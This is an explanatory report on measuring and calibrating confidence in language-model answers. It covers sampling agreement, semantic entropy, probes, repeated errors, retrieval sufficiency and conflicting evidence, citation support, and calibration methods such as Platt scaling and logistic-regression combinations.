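Two biographies of the same person rarely make exactly the same claims, so grouping whole biographies by meaning would leave nearly every one in its own group. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, therefore checked each sentence of an answer against 20 fresh answers to the same prompt. In one version, an entailment model estimates the probability that each fresh answer contradicts the sentence, and the sentence's score is the average of these probabilities. In another, a language model classifies each fresh answer as supporting the sentence or not. The researchers tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, in which annotators had found errors in 73% of the sentences. The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one passage requires generating 20 more and making about 160 comparisons.

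*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) applies a similar check to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scores the confidence of each sentence with the formula Yona and colleagues use for a model's certainty. If 3 of 20 fresh answers contradict a sentence, its confidence is 0.85.

The choice between checking for contradiction and checking for support matters when the fresh answers don't mention the claim. Suppose a sentence in a biography describes an invented sister, and none of the 20 fresh biographies mentions one. None of them contradicts the sentence, so Liu and Cohan's formula gives it a confidence of 1. A check for support would flag the sentence as a likely error, but it would also flag true details that the other biographies left out.

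Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about each claim directly. Their software splits a passage into factual claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. The model answers each question three more times, and the software computes the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. A claim's score is the average entropy across its questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, these scores separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

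### Temperature and the number of answers

Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated answers are nearly identical and agreement is close to 1 even if the model is uncertain. Higher temperatures produce more varied answers, but *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) notes that some of that variation is unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

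No single temperature is best. Kuhn and colleagues got the highest AUROC at 0.5, while *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that values from 0.8 to 1.0 worked best. Keeping the temperature fixed is more important than choosing a particular value, because an agreement of 0.9 at a low temperature is weaker evidence of certainty than 0.9 at a high one. Changing the temperature therefore requires checking calibration again.

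More answers make the score more precise. If a model gives its main answer 70% of the time in the long run, the standard error of the share measured from k answers is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / k. That is 0.14 for ten answers and 0.06 for fifty, so with ten answers this model will often score 0.6 or 0.8 instead of 0.7.

Entropy also tends to come out too low with few answers, because rare meanings may not appear. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), the average entropy of GPT-4o's solutions to 175 programming problems rose from 1.22 with 5 samples to 2.23 with 30, then grew much more slowly. So a threshold set with 5 answers would flag too many questions if a developer later switched to 30.

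*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of k to make scores with different numbers of answers comparable. The museum example would then score 0.80/2.30, or 0.35. This puts every score between 0 and 1, but doesn't make them fully comparable. If 100 answers split 70, 20 and 10, the entropy is still 0.80, but the normalised score falls to 0.17.

Sampling more answers improves error detection up to a point. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, the gains levelled off at about 15 answers, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough.

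### Cost and cheaper substitutes

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them takes more. The provider can generate the answers in parallel, so the delay may be small, but it still pays for all of them. The cost matters less when developers use agreement as a standard for judging a model's wording or as a training target, because they measure it in advance instead of for every user.

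Repeated answering takes less compute if it stops once a consensus has formed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* simulated this rule, which used 19.8 answers on average instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong just as often. Another way to reduce compute is to repeat only the doubtful questions. In *How Language Models Fail* (2026), token-level uncertainty from a single answer identified the questions that least needed repeats. Skipping repeats for the fifth of questions that two Qwen models answered most confidently missed almost none of the failures. But the single-answer signal couldn't replace agreement. It scored about 0.42, against 0.78 for agreement, on a scale where 1 means finding every failure without false alarms.

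Once trained, a probe can remove the need for repeated answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, with some loss of accuracy. Training requires repeated answers but no answer key. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy measured from repeated answers did better than such a probe on biomedical and medical questions.

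For long answers, a probe trained on labelled errors can do better than sampling. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. The probe adds almost no computation when used, but its training labels were expensive. Claude 4 Sonnet produced them using web search, and a human annotator agreed with only 84% of a sample of 50.

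### Errors that repeat

A model repeats what Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes" every time, so these answers get an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They state that it doesn't help with errors a model has learned from its training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well different signals detect errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's original wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the other errors but only 0.46 on the self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. This follows partly from the definition, which selects errors whose answers don't vary. But P(True)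 also did worse on the self-consistent errors, falling from 0.76 to 0.63, and a probe trained on the same kind of questions fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore fail to detect a growing share of their errors.

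Chat models often repeat the errors they make with high token probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that over 68% of such errors persisted across ten new attempts. Among answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95, agreement was almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found a similar problem in a larger commercial model. Students on a graduate course sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong, compared with 36% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but GPT-4.1 also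 showed higher agreement with no gain in accuracy in a controlled rerun on 48 questions. The pattern was similar in a small test of Anthropic's models, where 36% of high-agreement answers were wrong for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some of this agreement depended on the position of the options. When the researcher shuffled them, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answers fell from 50% to 29%, though the sample was small. The model chose the same content under every order for only 35% of the questions. Changing the order each time a question is repeated would reveal this kind of false agreement.

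Reasoning also makes errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, and calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question would be identical. With reasoning on, this probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond for the 32-billion-parameter model. It rose for both models on all five sets of questions tested. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, but the errors that remained were harder to notice by asking again.

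Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can have the same problem. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard task, and the automatic grader marked 52 of them as wrong. About 30% of those 52 were grading mistakes, which leaves roughly 36 real errors, more than half of the 61 cases.

A second model can catch some repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a second model's hidden states to a probe raised its AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. However, models' mistakes aren't always independent. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about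 twice as often as expected by chance. Models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when there are only three wrong options than on open questions, but agreement between two models still isn't proof that an answer is correct. For errors that persist when the question is reworded, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) suggests checking the answer against outside sources or removing unreliable training data.

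### A pre-registered comparison of three signals

In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, probes and sampling agreement on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They pre-registered their hypotheses and the rules for judging them. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, three on factual knowledge and three on mathematics. To measure agreement, they sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.8. The probes read the model's hidden state before it began to answer and predicted whether its sampled answers would vary more than usual.

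The researchers asked for stated confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one cost two and a pass scored zero. If a model had a stable level of confidence that it could report, the three formats should have ranked the questions similarly. The researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair, but the results were far lower:

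| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

About 87% of the confidence ratings were 90 or higher, so they varied too little to correlate much with anything. Yet in 27% of those high-confidence cases, the same model declined to answer when given the choice. Under this scoring, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that was really 90% confident should have answered.

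Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated signal, followed by the probes and then stated confidence. After recalibration, the three expected calibration errors were 0.043, 0.037 and 0.036, too close to support any ranking, so the prediction failed. These figures also covered different questions for each signal. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used the 842 questions for which they had all three:

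| | Stated confidence | Probe | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins (lower is better) | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.032 | 0.052 | 0.064 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.171 | 0.152 | 0.147 |

Agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence, and this gain of 0.032 outweighed a loss of 0.006 in reliability. Agreement may have been less well calibrated because ten answers give a coarse score that is often close to 0 or 1. Recalibrated stated confidence never exceeded 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set.

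The probe performed almost as well as agreement, with a Brier score of 0.152 against 0.147, and it needs no repeated answers once trained. Some of its performance may come from surface features of the questions. On factual questions, the researchers looked for the earliest layer at which each probe became useful. In 9 of 11 cases, the probe at that layer did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question.

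The advantage of agreement may not carry over to current frontier models. All five models were small and came from one family, and the matched questions came from only 10 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. The pre-registered test covered only calibration error, so the result on resolution still needs to be confirmed separately. Agreement works best when wrong answers are scattered, as they often are in small models. GPT-4.1 repeated its errors on GPQA Diamond, which suggests that agreement may discriminate less well in stronger models, at least on hard multiple-choice questions.

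## The quality of retrieved evidence

Repeated sampling can't detect an error that a model makes every time. Retrieved documents sometimes can, because they bring in information from outside the model. When a system answers from documents, developers can also measure:

- how similar each passage is to the question
- whether the passages contain enough information to answer it
- whether the passages agree with each other and with the model's memory, meaning what it learned in training
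- whether the answer follows from the passages

None of these is a probability that the answer is true. ChatGPT's wrong answer about the Pope came with a relevant source that contained the right name.

### Similarity between question and passage

Many retrieval systems turn the question and every passage into embeddings and rank the passages by cosine similarity:

$$s(q,d)=\frac{e_q\cdot e_d}{\lVert e_q\rVert\,\lVert e_d\rVert}$$

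Here e_q is the embedding of the question and e_d is the embedding of the passage. The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), every embedding has length 1, so the score equals the dot product in the numerator.

In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) use the question "When was Parasite's director born?" with three short passages about the film and its director. Word counts can stand in for embeddings here. Each important word counts once, "director" and "directed" count as the same word, and the full name Bong Joon-ho counts as one word.

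| Passage | Words shared with the question | Similarity | Gives a birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite* | *Parasite*, direct | 0.67 | No |
| Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969 | born | 0.33 | Yes |
| *Parasite* won an award in 2019 | *Parasite* | 0.29 | No |

The highest-scoring passage doesn't contain the answer. The passage with the birth year scores half as much because it doesn't mention the film. A real embedding model would give different numbers, since it also picks up related meanings, but real retrievers make similar mistakes.

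*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on pairs of documents. For a question about who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the game's title and mentioned its mixed reviews. The other stated that Ubisoft published it, but the rest of the document was about a town in Nigeria. In pairs like this, the retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. They also favoured documents that were short, matched names exactly or had the relevant information near the beginning. Fayyaz and colleagues designed the pairs to be difficult, and the retrievers are now old.

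*Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers, including the recent Qwen3-Embedding. It found that they gave higher scores to passages naming an answer that was likely according to the retriever's underlying model, even when the passage stated the wrong relation between the names. A retriever trained before 2025 might therefore favour passages that name Francis when someone asks who the Pope is. If so, retrieved documents would be less independent of what models learned in training than they appear.

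Retrieval is also harder when documents resemble each other. *RARE* (2026) tested whether the first ten results included all the relevant passages. Qwen3-8B scored 41% on legal documents and 63% on patents, which resembled each other less. The similarity score alone doesn't reveal these failures. As Chen and colleagues point out, a semantic search returns its top few passages even if the collection doesn't contain the answer.

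### Whether the passages are sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more useful measure. Context is sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. For the question about *Parasite*, the first two passages are sufficient only together.

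A system can check for sufficiency without an answer key, so it can do this for real users. However, context can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false. If a passage gave the wrong birth year for Bong, the context would still be sufficient.

Joren and colleagues labelled questions automatically by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one example. The model was right in 93% of 115 cases that people had labelled by hand. Searching the text for the correct answer was right in 81%, and it only works when the answer is already known.

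The models that Joren and colleagues tested still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could succeed. In other cases, the documents contained part of the answer and the model's memory supplied the rest. For example, one question was about which role an actress had played in a television series, and the documents named the actress but not the role. The automatic rater also made mistakes, but the researchers think the models' memory explains most of the correct answers.

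A system that declined every question with insufficient context would withhold many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead used logistic regression to predict errors from the model's confidence in its answer and a smaller model's yes-or-no label of whether the context was sufficient. The system declined to answer when the predicted risk of error exceeded a threshold. Developers can choose the threshold by trial on past questions or use conformal prediction to obtain a statistical guarantee.

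The share of the system's answers that were correct was 2–10% higher when it used the sufficiency label along with confidence than when it used confidence alone. The gain depended on the data. It exceeded 10% for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, when the system answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk of error. For the same model, the label produced no gain on the harder MuSiQue questions.

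Retrieval also made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Newer models have replaced all those in this study, including GPT-4o, so these percentages may not describe current systems.

A model can err by treating missing information as evidence. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model asked how much a company called Green Fields raised in December 2018. The documents cover 2018 but don't mention fundraising, and the model answers that the company raised nothing.

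Chen and colleagues found that instructions don't reliably prevent such answers. They told 12 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0–99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient evidence, and they declined up to 29.7% of 300 questions with sufficient evidence. Size alone didn't solve the problem, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 49% of the questions with insufficient evidence and the 14-billion-parameter one answered 41%. All 12 models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

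Chen and colleagues then built a separate scorer that rates the evidence before the model answers. It checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the whole set as sufficient. Given one sufficient and one insufficient case, the scorer ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time on average across six datasets, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model given the same task and 50% for chance. The scorer takes about 37 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, so a system could run it on every query and search again when the score is low.

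The separate scorer's advantage was clearest on questions about invented news, which no model could have learned in training. It ranked 77% of these pairs correctly, while methods that judged a generated answer were close to chance, at 50–52%, so confidence in an answer can be a poor measure of the evidence for it.

Some tests make sufficiency look easier to detect than it is. On the reading dataset SQuAD 2.0, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage distinguished answerable questions from unrelated ones 99% of the time. When people wrote unanswerable questions about the same passage, the method's accuracy fell to 57%. The second test is closer to the *Parasite* example, where the misleading passages are on the right subject.

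### Contradictory and irrelevant passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured how extra passages affect a model's stated confidence, using four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. When the passages came from a real search of Wikipedia, every model had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.4.

To find the cause, they gave the models one correct passage and then added two others. These were on the same subject but unhelpful, completely unrelated, or in support of a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the added passages. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows, with ranges for different positions of the correct passage:

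| Passages | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| With two on the same subject | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 |
| With two unrelated | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 |
| With two contradictory | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 |

Contradictory passages harmed calibration by far the most. The models made more mistakes, but their average confidence stayed about the same. Even unrelated passages made the models more confident.

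In one example, the question was which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from. The correct passage gave Rigel VII, and two false passages gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama detected the disagreement but answered Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence.

Liu and colleagues then trained the models to ignore irrelevant passages and to answer from memory if no passage helps or if the passages contradict each other. Each model generated 16 responses per question. The researchers kept the responses in which the model judged the passages correctly and followed these rules, then chose, for each question, the one whose confidence best matched whether the answer was right. This left about 2,000 training examples.

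After training, Llama's average ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.266 and its AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.751. Across the four models, the average ECE fell by 0.109. Putting the rules in the prompt alone reduced Llama's ECE to 0.314, so much of the gain didn't require training. The models also improved on passages from a real search, but the remaining errors were large, and even the best of the four models had an ECE of 0.264 in the main test.

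Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested whether the order of documents matters. They used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered under five conditions. Confidence was the probability of "yes" or "no", whichever was higher, as a share of the two combined. The averages were:

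| Documents | Share correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.813 |
| Wrong only | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.477 |
| Correct, then wrong | 82.5% | 0.084 | 0.754 |
| Wrong, then correct | 71.4% | 0.168 | 0.654 |

Reversing the order of the same two documents changed 11.4–25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes if the correct page came first and no if the wrong page came first, with almost exactly 100% confidence both times. The newest model, Qwen3.5-9B, was less sensitive to order, and its accuracy changed by only 2.1 percentage points.

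In Liu and colleagues' test with contradictory passages, Llama was better calibrated when the correct passage came last, so developers can't solve the problem by always putting the best passage first, even if they could identify it. Asking again with the documents in reverse order would expose many of the unstable answers, but it requires generating a second response.

Han and colleagues also trained a detector to recognise confidently wrong answers, and subtracted its score from the model's confidence. When only the wrong document was present and the system aimed to answer just the top quarter of questions, accuracy was 33.4 percentage points higher than with confidence alone. The detector's AUROC in that condition was 0.718, while a version trained on large drops in confidence, a more general sign of trouble, scored 0.460. But they trained a separate detector for each condition, and in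 real use no one would know in advance which kind of faulty evidence the system had received, so the gain could be much smaller.

A single false document is especially hard to detect because it can look entirely correct. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) creates such documents by replacing the answer in a correct passage with a plausible wrong one. Two of the five methods it tests also have the model answer without documents, so the system can compare the two answers.

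### Measuring conflict separately

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, build this comparison into the model. They add two small classifiers that read its hidden states. One sees the question with the documents, and the other sees the question alone. Each gives an evidence score e to four situations, which combine whether the model knows the answer with whether the documents contain it. The belief b in situation k and the remaining uncertainty u are

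$$b_k=\frac{e_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{4}{S},\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{4}(e_k+1)$$

With no evidence for any situation, S is 4 and the uncertainty is 1. If one situation has a score of 12 and the others have 0, the belief in that situation is 0.75 and the uncertainty is 0.25.

The method then adds up the beliefs that the documents do contain the answer ("supported") and that they don't ("unsupported"). The conflict between memory and documents is

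$$\kappa=m_{\text{mem}}(\text{sup})\,m_{\text{doc}}(\text{unsup})+m_{\text{mem}}(\text{unsup})\,m_{\text{doc}}(\text{sup})$$

Suppose the memory classifier gives 0.7 to "supported", 0.1 to "unsupported" and leaves 0.2 uncertain, while the document classifier gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in the same order. The conflict is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.57. If the memory classifier were mostly uncertain, with 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the conflict would be only 0.17. A single confidence score could not distinguish strong disagreement from lack of knowledge.

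Training gives extra weight to cases with high conflict and strong document evidence. On a combined score for answering and declining correctly, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.604, compared with 0.524 for the best competing method. Qwen3-8B scored 0.545, compared with 0.465, but declined only 41% of the questions it should have declined. The conflict formula compares two estimates of whether the documents contain the answer, rather than two answers, so it may miss a case where the model confidently remembers one date and the documents clearly give another.

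*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) compares the answers themselves, though only among documents. A small model extracts the answer from each passage, merges different wordings of the same answer, and scores how strongly the passage supports it. For example, if one passage gives 0.8 support to 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, and another gives 0.7 to 1987, with the rest uncertain, the conflict is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

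A standard way of combining evidence discards this conflict and rescales what remains, which would give a belief in 1986 of 0.55 and an uncertainty of 0.14. Hossain and colleagues' method can instead add the conflict to the uncertainty, which gives a belief in 1986 of 0.24 and an uncertainty of 0.62. Depending on the uncertainty, the system answers directly, explains that sources disagree, or declines to answer. On a set of ambiguous questions, its estimated rate of unsupported or false answers was 34.8%, compared with 45.3% for an earlier method that checks retrieval quality.

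### Falling back on memory

Companies often add retrieval because a model's memory is out of date, so the rule that a model should answer from memory when its sources conflict is debatable. Liu and colleagues argue that a model usually can't identify which contradictory passage is right, so the passages are a poor basis for confidence. They acknowledge that one of the passages may be correct and that memory may be outdated, but they aim to avoid overconfidence, even if this sometimes means giving up a correct answer.

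The accuracy results are mostly reassuring. Three of the four models improved by 1 to 2 percentage points after training, but Llama lost about 5. These figures cover all the rules and all kinds of passages, so they don't isolate the effect of the fallback rule.

Han and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test. The six models answered 82.4% of questions correctly without documents and 77.0% with two conflicting documents, averaged over both document orders. Every model did worse with the conflicting documents than from memory, so falling back on memory would have improved accuracy on these questions.

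Falling back on memory would not have improved the confidence signal. Answers from memory had an average ECE of 0.151 and an AUROC of 0.665. With conflicting documents, the averages over both orders were better, at 0.126 and 0.704. Each of Liu and colleagues' four models was also better calibrated with passages from Wikipedia than without retrieval, where their average ECEs ranged from 0.538 to 0.682. A system that falls back on memory therefore also needs to lower its confidence, as the trained version of Llama did on the *Simpsons* question, lowering it from 80% to 10%.

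The health questions also favour memory because they come from tests held between 2019 and 2022, so the models could have learned the answers in training. For the Pope question in May 2025, a search might have returned old articles naming Francis and new ones naming Leo XIV. A model that fell back on memory would have answered wrongly, but it could have resolved the conflict by checking the articles' dates. Liu and colleagues don't treat outdated passages separately from false ones. Their rule makes sense for settled facts, but for recent events it is safer to check the dates or tell the reader that the sources disagree.

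Shin and colleagues' method, by contrast, usually favours strong documents over the model's memory when the two conflict. This would help in the case of the new Pope, but it could do harm when the only document is false. In Han and colleagues' test, a single wrong document reduced accuracy from 82.4% to 42.5%.

### What a citation establishes

A citation gives the reader a place to check a claim, but the cited page may not exist, may not support the claim, or may be wrong. A citation also doesn't show that the model used the page, since the model may have written the claim from memory and then found a page to go with it.

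A person or an entailment model can check whether a cited page supports a claim by judging whether the claim follows from the page. Support differs from sufficiency, which is whether the documents contain an answer. When ChatGPT answered "Francis" to a question about the Pope, its source was sufficient but didn't support that answer.

Measurements of how often cited sources support an AI's claims vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports citation accuracy of 40–68% for three AI search engines and 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists results from two other tests. On DRBench, a set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks from 2025, the cited pages supported the claims in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.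 On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks from real use of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests use different tasks and scoring rules, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

The same paper found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by commercial models and research agents were fabricated. Tests of whether a cited page supports a claim usually assume that the page exists, so they can make citations look more reliable than they are. Software can easily catch many fabricated addresses by trying to open each one before showing it.

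A cited page can fully support a false claim, because the page itself may be wrong or out of date. A claim can also be correct without support from the cited page, as in more than half of the correct AI Overviews that Oumi tested. A label such as "supported by the cited page" is therefore easier to justify than "verified". Several citations are stronger evidence than one only if the pages got their information independently, because pages that copied the same error will all support the same false answer.

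## Converting raw signals into a displayed level of confidence

Token probability, agreement and retrieval similarity measure different things, and a score of 0.9 on any of them does not mean that an answer is 90% likely to be right. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) separates the work into two steps. Estimation produces a score that should be higher for correct answers, and calibration adjusts that score to match how often the answers are correct.

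Calibration needs held-out questions, which have known answers and played no part in building the signal. Developers run the system on these questions and record each answer's raw score and whether the answer was right. Suppose 200 of the answers score above 0.9 and 140 of them are right. When a new answer scores above 0.9, the display should show 70%.

If 70% of 200 answers are correct, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the long-run rate is probably between 64% and 76%. With only 20 answers, the standard error would be about 10 points, so a label such as "70%" would suggest more precision than the data support.

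### Binning, temperature scaling and Platt scaling

The example above uses binning. The developer divides the scores into ranges and gives every answer in range m the share of correct test answers in that range:

$$\hat p_m=\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i\in m}y_i$$

Here n_m is the number of test answers in the range, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Binning makes no assumption about how scores relate to correctness, but it treats scores of 0.91 and 0.99 alike. Narrower bins would separate them, but each would contain fewer answers and give a less reliable percentage.

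Temperature scaling uses a formula with one adjustable number, T, instead of bins. For a score s between 0 and 1, it is

$$\hat p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(s)=\ln\frac{s}{1-s},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The developer chooses the T that best fits the held-out results. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. This T has the same mathematical role as the temperature used in sampling, but here it changes the displayed score, not the answer. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for every T, so temperature scaling can't correct a system whose answers at 0.5 are right only 40% of the time.

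Platt scaling can, because it adds a second number. It is a logistic regression with the raw score as its only input:

$$\hat p=\sigma\bigl(w\cdot\operatorname{logit}(s)+b\bigr)$$

With w = 0.5 and b = −0.25, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.70 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.44. Both methods need less data than ten bins do, but they assume that the errors follow a smooth curve. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits a step function that never decreases as the raw score rises.

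Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, fitted these methods on 30% of the questions in each of three datasets and tested them on the other 70%. Across five open models, Platt scaling improved calibration most consistently. Isotonic regression also worked well in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), where it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence from 0.618 to 0.029 on PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

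Such a large drop doesn't mean the signal became better at finding errors. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive w keep all answers in the same order, and isotonic regression can only merge neighbouring scores, so none of them can help a signal like System A's.

### Combining several signals

Logistic regression can also take several signals at once. With token probability t, sampling agreement a and a rating r of the retrieved evidence, such as a score for sufficient context, the estimate is

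$$\hat p=\sigma(b+w_t\,t+w_a\,a+w_r\,r)$$

The held-out answers determine the weights. Suppose they give b = −3, w_t = 1, w_a = 3 and w_r = 1.5. An answer with t = 0.9, a = 0.7 and r = 0.8 then gets a confidence of 77%. If the evidence rating r were 0.2, the same answer would get 57%.

*AB-RAG* (2026) combines similar signals with a simpler formula, a weighted sum of token probability or agreement, the match between answer and evidence, and how cleanly the search separated relevant from irrelevant passages. It then clips the result to between 0 and 1. This doesn't make the score a probability, so the score would still need calibration against known answers.

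Combining two signals helps less if they tend to be high or low together. Suppose half of all answers are right, and that high token probability and high agreement each, on their own, indicate an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two signals were independent among right answers and among wrong ones, an answer with both would have odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of being right. If agreement were high in exactly the same cases as token probability, the chance would still be only 80%. Real signals usually fall between these extremes. Logistic regression can account for the overlap because it fits all the weights together, whereas multiplying separately calibrated odds would count the shared evidence twice.

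The signals in a long list often overlap a lot. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) lists more than 20 signals that could be combined, and several are different summaries of the same token probabilities, such as their minimum and average entropy.

Developers can test whether a signal improves the prediction by fitting the regression with and without it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) did this for stated confidence, using a regression that predicted whether the model would later endorse its own answer. Adding stated confidence to a regression that already contained token probability and the answer's correctness raised the AUROC from 0.766 to 0.865. The gain could be smaller when predicting whether the answer is correct.

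The best weights also vary between uses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) finds that the ranking of individual signals depends on the dataset and the model, and recommends tuning the combination for each application. Combining more inputs requires more labelled answers. *VERDI* (2026) limits its regression to seven inputs and penalises large weights because some of its datasets have only about 500 cases.

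A combined score can be calibrated on average and still be too high or too low for particular kinds of answers. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined answers by Qwen3-8B to computer-security questions. Among answers scored at 70–80% confidence, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But where the model's written reasoning presented several answers as plausible, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

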